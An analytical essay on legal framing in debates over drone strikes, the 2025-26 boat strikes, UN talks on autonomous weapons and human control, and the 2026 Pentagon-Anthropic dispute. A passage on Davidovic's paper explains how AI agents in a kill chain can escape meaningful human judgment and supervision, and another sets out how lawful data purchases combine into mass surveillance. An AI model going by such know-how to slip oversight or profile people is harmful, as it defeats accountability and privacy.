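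Critics of drone strikes appeal to the laws of war as a limit on killing, but the same laws authorise a great deal of it. A commander may lawfully fire a missile that will kill civilians if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. A family that asks whether such a strike was legal may therefore be told that it was. The geographer Derek Gregory argues that states also change the law by operating at its margins.

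He was also concerned about the people who were not hit. In Pakistan's tribal areas, drones hummed overhead all day, and nobody knew when one would fire. Parents kept their children home from school. Shopkeepers lost business because customers were afraid to gather, and families cancelled funerals in case the mourners looked suspicious from the air. A lawyer who examines a strike starts with the explosion, but this harm occurs even if no missile lands.

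Gregory's last concern was injury to bodies. Brennan had compared strikes to surgery on a tumour. Relatives described collecting pieces of the dead without knowing whether they had the right person, and a doctor could not tell burnt human flesh from that of cattle. Gregory argues that lawyers' dry vocabulary does little to challenge Brennan's comparison because it is just as sanitised.

These omissions are real, but it is less clear that legal debate caused them. *Living Under Drones*, a 2012 report by law school clinics at Stanford and New York University, provides much of the evidence about life beneath the drones. It describes the fear and the cancelled funerals in detail and also makes legal arguments.

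The best British evidence is a study of press coverage of British targeted killings, introduced in *New Report* (2020) by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones. The study looked at *The Guardian*, *The Times*, the *Daily Mail* and the BBC. It found that coverage often focused on either the legality of a single strike or the crimes of the man killed, and that ethical debate was conspicuously missing. The Canary reports that 77 of the 112 BBC articles included statements supporting the strikes' legality. Drone Wars UK puts most of the blame on the government, which released a few details about each target and refused to discuss its policy. Journalists had little else to report, but they could still quote a minister and a lawyer who disagreed about whether a strike was legal.

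It was also lawyers and legislators who tried to widen the subject. Drone Wars UK's *Truth and consequences* recounts how Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights decided to investigate the legal basis of targeted killing as a policy, not just the strike on Khan. The committee asked ministers for "urgent clarification", and the government insisted that it had no "targeted killing" policy. Parliament's intelligence committee meanwhile planned to review the intelligence behind the strikes on three British men. Rights & Security International's *Limited accountability* explains that Cameron restricted the review to the strike on Khan. That restriction was the prime minister's decision and had nothing to do with the law.

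### What legal pressure achieved

Defenders of legal argument can point to documents that the public would otherwise never have seen. The ACLU and *The New York Times* sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the memo approving al-Awlaki's killing, and in 2014 an appeals court ordered the government to release it. The judges reasoned that officials had already made much of its legal analysis public. The speeches and white paper meant to reassure people had made the memo harder to keep secret. Another ACLU lawsuit led the government to publish its 2013 rules in 2016, the same year it released its first totals for civilian deaths.

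Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht, is more critical in *Drug Boats, Drone Strikes and the Dangers of Avoiding Mirrors*. The paper describes the casualty totals as incomplete and in some cases implausibly low, and notes that the government refused to publish strike-by-strike assessments that outsiders could check. President Trump relaxed the rules in 2017 and dropped the annual casualty report in 2019. It is also uncertain whether legal criticism produced the limits. Strikes had already become less frequent in 2011, partly because Washington paused them for two months after NATO aircraft killed two dozen Pakistani soldiers.

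The defenders are more convincing when they say that people kept making other kinds of argument besides legal ones. In January 2012 the political analyst Peter Singer pointed out in a *New York Times* essay, "Do Drones Undermine Democracy?", that Congress had not voted once on the strikes in Pakistan in more than seven years. His point was structural, as was the complaint the paper's editors made a few months later under the headline "Too Much Power for a President". In 2012 the peace group Code Pink also organised a "drone summit" with two legal charities, the Center for Constitutional Rights and Reprieve. According to The Nation's *The Drone Summit and Why the Washington Correspondents’ Dinner Wasn’t Funny*, Reprieve's founder, a lawyer, showed the audience photographs of injured victims.

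In *Drones and Cognitive Dissonance* (2013), Brooks, a law professor at Georgetown, looked beyond the law. Brooks thought many popular objections to drones were weak. Drones kill from a distance, but so did the crossbow, and drone crews may see their victims more clearly than bomber pilots do. Brooks was more troubled that drones make force seem easier to use. They cost less than fighter jets and put no American pilot at risk, so a president faces little political backlash and can claim that Congress need not be consulted. They also kill fewer bystanders, which makes strikes easier to justify morally. Brooks worried about strategy as much as legality, and warned that the government's legal theories could undermine the rule of law.

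### Moyn's three effects

Brooks's last point, that fewer civilian deaths make force easier to use, is close to the main argument of Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor at Yale. In *Humane* (2021), he argued that Americans had made their wars less brutal and, partly for that reason, endless. In *Lawless in Gaza* (2026), he applies this argument to Israel's war and asks readers to judge legal claims by their political effects as well as by whether they are correct. In October 2023 Western leaders urged Israel to obey the laws of war in Gaza but said almost nothing about whether it should invade or when it would have to stop. Moyn sees three possible effects of this focus on how a war is fought.

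*Legitimation* means that a war becomes easier to accept when it appears to follow the rules. Moyn's example is Obama, whose promise of a war on terror without torture quieted many people who had opposed George W. Bush. Critics replied that it is easy to respect the rules on prisoners if you kill suspects instead of capturing them.

The second effect is *perpetuation*, in which making war more humane can prolong it. The Austrian peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner feared this in 1899, when a peace conference at The Hague turned into an attempt to make war less cruel. Moyn finds a modern version in American officials' advice to Israel. They warned that heavy Palestinian casualties would increase pressure to end the campaign, whereas a more targeted one could last longer.

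Moyn's *displacement* is the closest of the three to crowding out. People who argue about the conduct of a war have less time and energy for other questions, such as how far a state's right of self-defence extends or what a peace settlement would look like. Moyn contrasts the photographs of the My Lai massacre, which strengthened a large movement against the Vietnam War in 1969, with the 2004 photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The Abu Ghraib photographs set off an argument about detention and torture, but there was no lasting peace movement for them to strengthen.

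Moyn concedes that in Gaza the first effect was the opposite. Legal criticism, including South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, made the war illegitimate in the eyes of millions, perhaps billions, of people. Many concluded from the way Israel fought that it should not be fighting at all. But Moyn doubts that this will bring peace, because a state can keep fighting after it loses its reputation.

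This concession makes the theory harder to test. If legal scrutiny can either strengthen a war's legitimacy or destroy it, the theory has to predict when each will happen. Moyn suggests that enough convincing violations will destroy that legitimacy. That is plausible, but it means legal criticism is least useful against a government that follows most of the rules, which is roughly how the Obama administration described itself.

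### Replies to Moyn

In *The fight for humane war*, a review of *Humane*, Keenan (2022) accepts that American wars have become both less brutal and longer, but disputes that one change caused the other. Keenan first objects to the comparison with Vietnam. More than 2.7 million Americans served in that war, and about 58,000 died. Almost every young man risked the draft, so nearly every family had a reason to care. About 775,000 served in Afghanistan over its first 18 years, and the wars there and in Iraq together killed some 7,000 American service members. The public also remembered the attacks of 11 September 2001. These differences could explain why Abu Ghraib did not end a war, even if lawyers distracted no one. Enormous crowds also marched against the invasion of Iraq, so plenty of people did ask whether the war should happen, though they failed to stop it.

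Keenan also offers rival explanations for endless war. Commanders want to protect their own troops, and precise weapons help them do so while killing fewer civilians. The United States has built a network of bases and agencies that politicians are afraid to shrink, and it carried out counterterrorism operations in 85 countries between 2018 and 2020. If these are the main causes, the wars would have dragged on under looser rules too, and more people would have died. This matters because Moyn's argument may encourage lawyers to stop doing work that saves lives.

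I would add a doubt about Moyn's evidence for legitimation.

He cites polls in which most Americans approved of the strikes, but the largest group of respondents could not name the countries that American drones were hitting. Respondents who didn't know where the strikes were happening had probably not been persuaded by a speech about their legality. Survey experiments have since tested more directly whether legal arguments change support for drone strikes.

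### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 the US military bombed a small boat in the Caribbean carrying eleven people, whom the Trump administration called "narco-terrorists". Two men survived and clung to the wreckage until a second strike killed them about 41 minutes later. The attack was the first of many, and the administration publicised it at once. But the loudest outcry came almost three months later, when *The Washington Post* reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had given a spoken order to "kill everybody". By then the military was close to its 22nd strike and had killed more than 80 people (Anderson and Orpett, 2025, *The Troubling Defense of the Second Strike*). Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, told Congress that he had received no such order. He said he had ordered the second strike himself because the wreck might still hold cocaine and the men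 might be rescued and go back to trafficking.

Anderson and Orpett explain why this strike caused more alarm than the rest. The administration argues that drug smuggling amounts to an armed attack on the United States, and that the president has "determined" that the country is in an armed conflict with the cartels. Few international lawyers accept this theory. But the second strike looks unlawful even under it, because the laws of war forbid attacks on the shipwrecked. The Pentagon's manual gives an order to fire on them as an example of a clearly illegal order.

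The administration's premise drew in even experts who rejected it. Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* states that there was no armed conflict, so the laws of war did not apply and nobody had committed a war crime. It then applies those laws at length, "counterfactually", because the administration claimed to be following them.

Harrison (2026), in *The Boat Strikes Aren’t Part of a War. They’re Murder*, argues that this is the wrong discussion. Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, wrote in late August, after 67 strikes had killed at least 223 people. A war crime can happen only in a war, so anyone who calls the second strike a war crime has accepted that there is a war. Members of Congress who complain that Trump never asked them to authorise the campaign have accepted this too. Harrison observes that if the president were having suspected drug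 dealers shot in American cities, Congress would not respond by telling him to ask its permission first. The table sets out the legal questions that critics have asked.

| Legal question | What it takes for granted | What a ruling for the critics would condemn |
|---|---|---|
| Was the second strike a war crime? | The United States is at war with traffickers | One strike and two deaths |
| Did the president need Congress's approval? | The strikes are acts of war | The missing vote |
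| Did the targets have drugs or weapons on board? | Boats that carry them are fair targets | Strikes on boats without them |
| Were the strikes murder? | Nothing about a war | All 67 strikes |

All four are legal questions, and the last is the widest. It leads directly to the structural question of whether a president can create a war by announcing it and then kill the people he names as enemies. Harrison points out that such a power has no obvious limit and could be turned on Americans at home. The question about Congress concerns who decides, but it does not address this power. Here, which legal question critics chose seems to have mattered more than the fact that they were arguing about law.

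Gregory's argument therefore needs to change. He is right that the laws of war permit a lot of killing, but human rights law, which applies in peacetime, permits far less. For example, police may not shoot a suspected smuggler who threatens nobody. People also talked about the two men in the water because of the legal rule about the shipwrecked, so that rule did not hide the victims' bodies. It did, however, draw attention away from the nine people whom the first strike killed.

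Moyn's account fits the case better. The uproar was about conduct, and it did not stop the campaign. Between early December and late August the military carried out 45 more strikes and killed at least 136 more people. In October 2025 the navy had rescued two men from another wrecked vessel and sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador, which showed that the military could treat survivors lawfully and still continue the campaign. But this does not prove that talk of war crimes prolonged the campaign. A Senate resolution to end the strikes failed that same October because only two Republicans supported it. Harrison acknowledges that such resolutions could stop the strikes if they passed.

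The narrow question also has some merit. The second strike was unlawful even on the administration's own terms, so it troubled Republicans who had accepted the war, and the leaders of both parties on the armed services committees promised an inquiry. Anderson and Orpett used the occasion to explain why the entire campaign was probably illegal, so attention to one strike could spread to the others. Harrison argues, however, that narrow charges are fragile, because a prosecutor who brought war crimes charges would first have to prove that a war existed, and would probably fail.

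Harrison and Dorsey disagree about how the United States got here. Harrison thinks the drone strikes on al-Qaeda were different in kind, since Congress had authorised force against the group in 2001 and there were, broadly speaking, real wars. Jeh Johnson, who gave one of the legal speeches of 2012 as the Pentagon's chief lawyer, has made a similar claim. Dorsey replies that Johnson and his colleagues stretched the 2001 law and the meaning of "imminent" until a less careful president could go further. Many critics in 2012 asked whether strikes met the government's conditions, but fewer asked whether the government should get to decide where the war was.

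Some politicians did raise the wider question about the boat strikes. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen called them murder, and the Republican Rand Paul called them extrajudicial killings. When Harrison asked congressional aides why so few others had followed, they said some lawmakers were afraid of looking weak on drugs or too harsh on the military.

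## How a treaty forum's mandate shaped the debate on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without human intervention, first came before the United Nations as a human rights question. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on them to the Human Rights Council in Geneva. He suggested that even if such weapons obeyed the laws of war and saved lives on average, it might still be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill.

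Six months later, states took the subject to a different body. Heyns's question has since had only a minor place in the official texts.

### A convention about weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has 128 member states. Its full title refers to weapons that may be "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". The Swiss Mission in Geneva lists the subjects of the convention's five protocols: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war.

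In November 2013 the members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons "in the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. After three rounds of informal talks, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016. The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 kept almost the same phrase (United Nations, 2025).

A bullet from an autonomous gun injures people the same way as any other bullet, so delegates had little to say about excessive injury. They concentrated on the narrow legal questions of whether the weapons could distinguish civilians from fighters and whether their attacks would be proportionate.

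This approach predated the talks. Human Rights Watch, whose adoption of the issue mattered so much in Carpenter's account, had already argued in November 2012 that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the laws of war. But once the talks were taking place under a weapons treaty, campaigners had strong reason to keep making that argument.

The convention also works by consensus, which in practice gives every member a veto, so any new rule needs wording that Russia and the United States will accept. Members can still reach agreement, as they did in 1995 when they banned lasers designed to blind people. They banned these weapons because of the injury they cause, even though lasers can be extremely precise. That argument is harder to make about autonomy.

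### What human control came to mean

Most of the talks have been about *human control*, meaning how far people understand, direct and can stop what a system does. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. It wanted people to control each individual attack, and it later explained that someone who presses a button because a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any real sense. The United States preferred the language of its 2012 directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

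In 2019 the convention's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, and "meaningful human control" was not among them. One principle is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". Under another, which the experts added that year, "human-machine interaction" should ensure lawful use and may take place "at various stages of the life cycle". An army could arguably satisfy this principle through careful design and testing, with nobody watching when the weapon fires.

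Later drafts were more demanding. Digital Watch reports that a draft of November 2024 would have prohibited systems that lacked human control and judgment. By December 2025, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapons systems), this had become a requirement with a purpose attached: "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. States should provide it through measures that include:

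- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations and giving "due regard" to ethical considerations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its mission without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it disables or destroys itself;
- confinement to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

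This list deserves some credit, even from critics of legal framing. Another part of the draft calls for testing and training so that operators understand what a weapon can do. Together, the provisions cover understanding, directing and stopping a weapon, and diplomats produced these provisions while arguing about compliance with the law. But the word "should" leaves states free to ignore the measures, and the firm prohibitions mostly repeat what the laws of war already forbid.

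Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that in January 2026 the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, moved the provisions on human judgment and control out of the section on existing law. That could have helped states that wanted to treat control as something new. The final session, from 31 August to 4 September, went less well for them. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch delegate Bonnie Docherty urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

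The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting, records Robert in den Bosch describing the adopted elements as a requirement of "control and human judgment". Read literally, this does not require a human to do the controlling. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey puts on record its understanding that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not call for constant direct control.

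| Version | Key wording | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | "meaningful human control" | A person who understands the situation controls each attack |
| Guiding principles, 2019 | "human-machine interaction" | People take part at some stage, possibly well before the weapon is used |
| Draft of December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Enough judgment and control to keep the weapon's use lawful, varying with the situation |
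| Chair's account of the elements adopted in September 2026 | "control and human judgment" | Human judgment, and control of some kind, to ensure compliance with the law that applies in war |

Austria's delegate told the same preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. In den Bosch called the result "monumental" because every member had agreed to it after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

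### Whether campaigners should put dignity first

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer urged campaigners to lead with human dignity. The campaign had relied heavily on the claim that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from fighters, and Rosert and Sauer pointed out that this objection would disappear if engineers fixed the errors. The dignity objection is that a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life, so the people it selects and kills are treated as data points. This objection would still apply if sensors improved, and it also covers soldiers, whom the rule on distinguishing civilians does not protect.

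Earlier campaigns could rely on the argument from error because the weapons they opposed were never going to improve much. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it. Software can improve, and AI has improved quickly since 2019.

Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly shoot a civilian in three out of every thousand encounters, and an autonomous gun does so in one. The first objection, that the gun makes mistakes, becomes a reason to use it, because the laws of war require commanders to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The second objection, that nobody decided the particular person in front of the gun should die, is as strong as before.

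But anyone who holds to the second objection has to accept two more civilian deaths in every thousand encounters to keep a human at the checkpoint, and the families of the dead might object to that. Being killed by a human may not be much more dignified, since soldiers kill out of panic and hatred, and an artillery crew may never learn whom its shells hit. Rosert and Sauer's advice rests on a sound prediction about which argument will last, but that does not settle whether the argument is right.

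Russia already makes a version of the argument from accuracy. At the preparatory meeting its delegate said that autonomous weapons had "big advantages" under the laws of war, and that the methods of human control "should be left up to states to decide". The wording of the December draft is vulnerable to this kind of argument. If human control is needed *to ensure* compliance with the law, a government with a weapon that complies better without it can say that human control is no longer needed.

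The usual reply to Rosert and Sauer is that states do not agree on what dignity requires. Almost all of them endorse the word, but it has no settled meaning in weapons law, and a delegate can reasonably doubt that being shot by a machine is more degrading than being shot by a soldier. The laws of war are the only detailed rules on fighting that every party to the talks accepts, and every state has ratified the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Russia says that it needs no new restrictions, but it joined a consensus that control and human judgment are necessary, probably because the text presented them as a means of obeying rules Russia already accepted. Russia would be very unlikely to sign a statement that killing by machine violates human dignity.

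A delegate could also argue from dignity without leaving the laws of war, because the December draft repeats an old clause that keeps civilians and combatants protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. Campaigners have also used ethical language in the talks. Stop Killer Robots (2025), the coalition that leads the campaign, told the experts that states should "reject the automation of killing".

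A ban on weapons that target people would turn the dignity objection into a rule that a court could apply. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed such a ban in a working paper for the final session. Docherty also wanted the ban, along with references to human rights law, but was willing to leave both for later negotiations. Article 36 had taken a similar view in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (2025), calling the ban critical but unlikely to be won soon. The draft's measure about "military objects" comes closest to such a ban, because a person is not an object, but its stated purpose is to reduce harm to civilians.

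Dignity concerns what a state owes to the person it kills, so it also does not quite address the structural question of whether a society can still decide when to fight and when to stop. A weapon could be consistent with every idea of dignity and still let a president start a war that no voter would notice. Brooks made much the same point about drones.

### The review conference of November 2026

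The convention's members meet about every five years to review it. The seventh review conference, from 16 to 21 November 2026, had to decide what would follow the experts' mandate. Support for a treaty had grown. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). After the experts' final session, Human Rights Watch called the weakened report a good enough starting point in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

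The legal news site Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a legally binding protocol. It describes Stop Killer Robots' tally from midway through the conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, as the number of states that support or are open to negotiating a binding instrument. The tally is often quoted less carefully as the number of states that want a ban.

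The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons, and it blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold, who wanted a treaty, describes the rest of the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Most states at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, opponents had added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, then a protocol again, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

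At about two on Saturday morning, the draft before delegates included the words "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. States will decide only at the end whether it will be binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a press release from the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, that describes the mandate as one "to begin drafting an instrument". This matches Jurist's and Løvold's accounts, although the ministry called the mandate a significant step forward and the Red Cross regretted it.

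Both critics and defenders of legal framing can cite this episode. Once everyone agreed that the question was compliance with the laws of war, Russia could easily answer that those laws already apply. Critics would say that Russia would have had no such answer in a debate about whether machines should kill at all. However, most governments at the conference accepted the legal question and still wanted new law, arguing that the laws of war did not anticipate automated targeting. They lost because Russia used its veto, and it could have vetoed a proposal based on dignity just as easily.

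### The General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and its members can discuss whatever subjects they want. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons from "humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives". At further consultations in New York in May 2025, diplomats could talk about human rights, policing or the spread of the weapons to armed groups without having to show that the subject fell within a weapons treaty.

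The General Assembly has deferred to the narrower forum in Geneva. Its 2025 resolution won the votes of 156 states, but Stop Killer Robots complains that it only encourages states to "conduct further exchanges" and arranges no further consultations. The campaign describes the resolution as an attempt to support the experts in Geneva without prejudging their work. Russia told the September meeting that discussing the issue in any other forum would be counterproductive. One would expect a state with a veto to prefer this, although Britain also called the convention "uniquely suited" to the subject.

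Løvold concludes that states serious about autonomous weapons must now negotiate outside the CCW. The UN General Assembly could start treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined that treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way might contain everything the campaigners want and apply to hardly any of the armies most likely to use such weapons. Bans can still influence states that stay outside them. The United States has not joined the 1997 landmine treaty, which supporters negotiated outside the CCW after losing patience with it, but has largely stopped laying anti-personnel mines since then.

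The choice of forum also determined which technology the debate covered. The December draft covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. Software that picks the target but leaves a soldier to fire is outside that definition. States discuss such software in separate meetings on military AI. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warned that they might be missing an opportunity to bring the two discussions together.

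### When human judgment has no effect

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) shows why this separation matters. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The paper is about AI agents, which are systems built around a language model that make their own plans and use other tools to carry them out. Armies want such agents to combine reports from drones, radar, intercepted calls and patrols into a single picture of the battlefield. The US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents to support everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", and the department's quarrel with Anthropic over contract terms that spring revealed how widely American forces already used language models. It is less clear how far any army has gone in using agents to combine its data.

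In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and tells the agent to find out which. The agent splits the task into smaller ones, moves sensors, chooses between two conflicting reports, and may accept less certainty than usual because its memory records that shade once changed a vehicle's apparent colour. It also decides when to consult a human. The commander then sees a probable answer and the reasons for it.

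Under Davidovic's modest minimum standard for human judgment, a human decision should be a key part of explaining and justifying why a strike hit one truck and not another. In the example, the real explanation is the thousands of small choices the agent made. The commander approved the result but could hardly have judged it independently. Davidovic therefore argues that using such agents to combine data for lethal strikes is incompatible with the "context-appropriate human judgment and control" that the Geneva draft requires.

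Even if the definition did cover such an agent, an army could claim to meet most of the draft's measures. The operation has a chain of command and limits on time and area, and somebody can switch the agent off. A lawyer can check the strike against the agent's summary of the facts. The rule against a system significantly changing its mission might apply, but the agent's operators could reply that the mission, finding the hostage, never changed. The commander is in much the same position as the overworked caseworker in the welfare example.

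Davidovic argues that the judgment people exercise when they build and test an agent may not be enough, because an agent that sets its own sub-goals and learns from experience can move so far from its designers' intentions that they no longer explain what it does. Live supervision does not solve the problem either, because only another AI could keep up with the agent. Davidovic accepts that it is an open question whether people have enough control when they supervise an AI that supervises another AI.

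The argument is weaker where it treats all loss of detailed control as new. Commanders have always relied on intelligence officers whose reasoning they could not reconstruct, although they can question an officer and a court can punish one. The argument is also conceptual and includes no data on how often commanders reject an agent's recommendation or how often they are right to do so, though armies could collect it. The December draft already calls for realistic testing and for measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but only for weapons that meet its definition.

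## The 2026 dispute over "any lawful use" of AI by the US military

In Geneva, most governments wanted limits on military AI that went beyond existing law. In January 2026, by contrast, the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) told its AI suppliers to accept lawfulness as the only limit on how it could use their products, and one supplier refused.

### From a contract clause to a blacklist

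The fullest public record of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The facts it sets out are mostly undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. Their terms of use were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department nevertheless gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude, so the two prohibitions existed only as written terms.

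In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy memo ordering officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft clauses by email over the winter with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later remarked that the first threat implied the company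 was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Defense Department up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

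Hegseth did not sign the formal decision until 3 March. The law he cited defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei more contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### How lawful pieces add up to surveillance

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". If such surveillance is already illegal, Anthropic's first exception neither restricted the department nor protected anyone. Anthropic replied that much of what people would call mass surveillance is legal.

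In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. But phone apps also record location, and data brokers sell those records. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it bought. The Defense Department's intelligence rules also treat information that anyone can buy as publicly available.

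The records that data brokers sell usually don't include names. But a phone that is at one house at night and at a school on weekdays probably belongs to a teacher who lives in that house, and the buyer can find the teacher's name in property records. Political donations, licence-plate sightings and public posts can then reveal the teacher's politics, religion and friends. Each purchase may be lawful, and no law clearly forbids combining the records.

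For a long time, the work needed to compile profiles of people limited surveillance. If each profile took an analyst a day, a thousand analysts would need more than a thousand years to cover every American adult. If an AI agent could do it for a dollar a person, covering them all would cost about as much as three fighter jets. Surveillance that was legal but impractical would become practical without any change in the law.

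Judges have noticed the problem of combining data. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held that tracking a car by GPS for a month was a search, even though each trip was in public, because a month of trips reveals far more than any one of them. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 2012 on the narrower ground that police had attached a device to the car. It has not decided whether the appeals court's reasoning covers data the government buys.

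Amodei made this argument in an email to Michael, writing that AI made surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". In a memo to staff, which The Information published in early March, he claimed that near the end of the private negotiations the department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing "bulk acquired data".

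The law does impose some limits. Military intelligence units need an authorised purpose, such as catching foreign spies, before they collect information about Americans, and the Privacy Act restricts the files that agencies keep on individuals. There is no public evidence that the department planned to profile the population. But a purpose requirement limits why officials may collect information much more than it limits how many people they collect it about, so a search for one spy could take in a whole city.

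### What Pentagon policy requires of autonomous weapons

The department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, does not ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own. It requires "appropriate" human judgment, but nobody has to approve each shot. A commander might exercise that judgment by sending a swarm of drones into a given area for an hour.

The directive also requires realistic testing. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. The department can rewrite the directive as long as it notifies Congress. Parnell said in February that the department did not want AI weapons that "operate without human involvement", but a commander's decision to launch the swarm is human involvement.

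Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough to operate them, given the consequences of a mistake. Like the campaigners' argument from error in Geneva, this objection would no longer apply if the models improved enough. The exception is also narrow, since it would not cover Davidovic's commander, who approves a strike after an AI agent has combined the intelligence and picked out the truck. So even before the lawsuits, Anthropic and the department were arguing about only a small part of what the military might do with AI.

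### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. The part of its contract that it published let the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes" and then listed existing laws and policies on surveillance and weapons. It prohibited the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy required human control. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, so this clause may exclude very little.

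OpenAI relied more on practical safeguards. Its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety filters, and staff with security clearances would oversee the work. It also said that the contract referred to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so that the department could not loosen the limits later by changing its own rules. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater".

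After several days of criticism, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI and the department added new terms. These prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data that the government has bought. They do not cover information that the department gathers about Americans by accident. Still, the department had accepted a limit from OpenAI that probably goes beyond current law, on the same point it had disputed with Anthropic.

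Anthropic's supporters can take this as a sign that the department was punishing the company for its public criticism. The department's defenders can answer that OpenAI had accepted the principle of lawful use first, and that the new terms recorded the limits as the department itself understood them.

### Two lawsuits

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

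| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 provision on defence procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocked the government's actions | 8 April: three judges refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |
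| What follows | No government-wide ban, and no ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | The department may keep Claude out of its supply chain |

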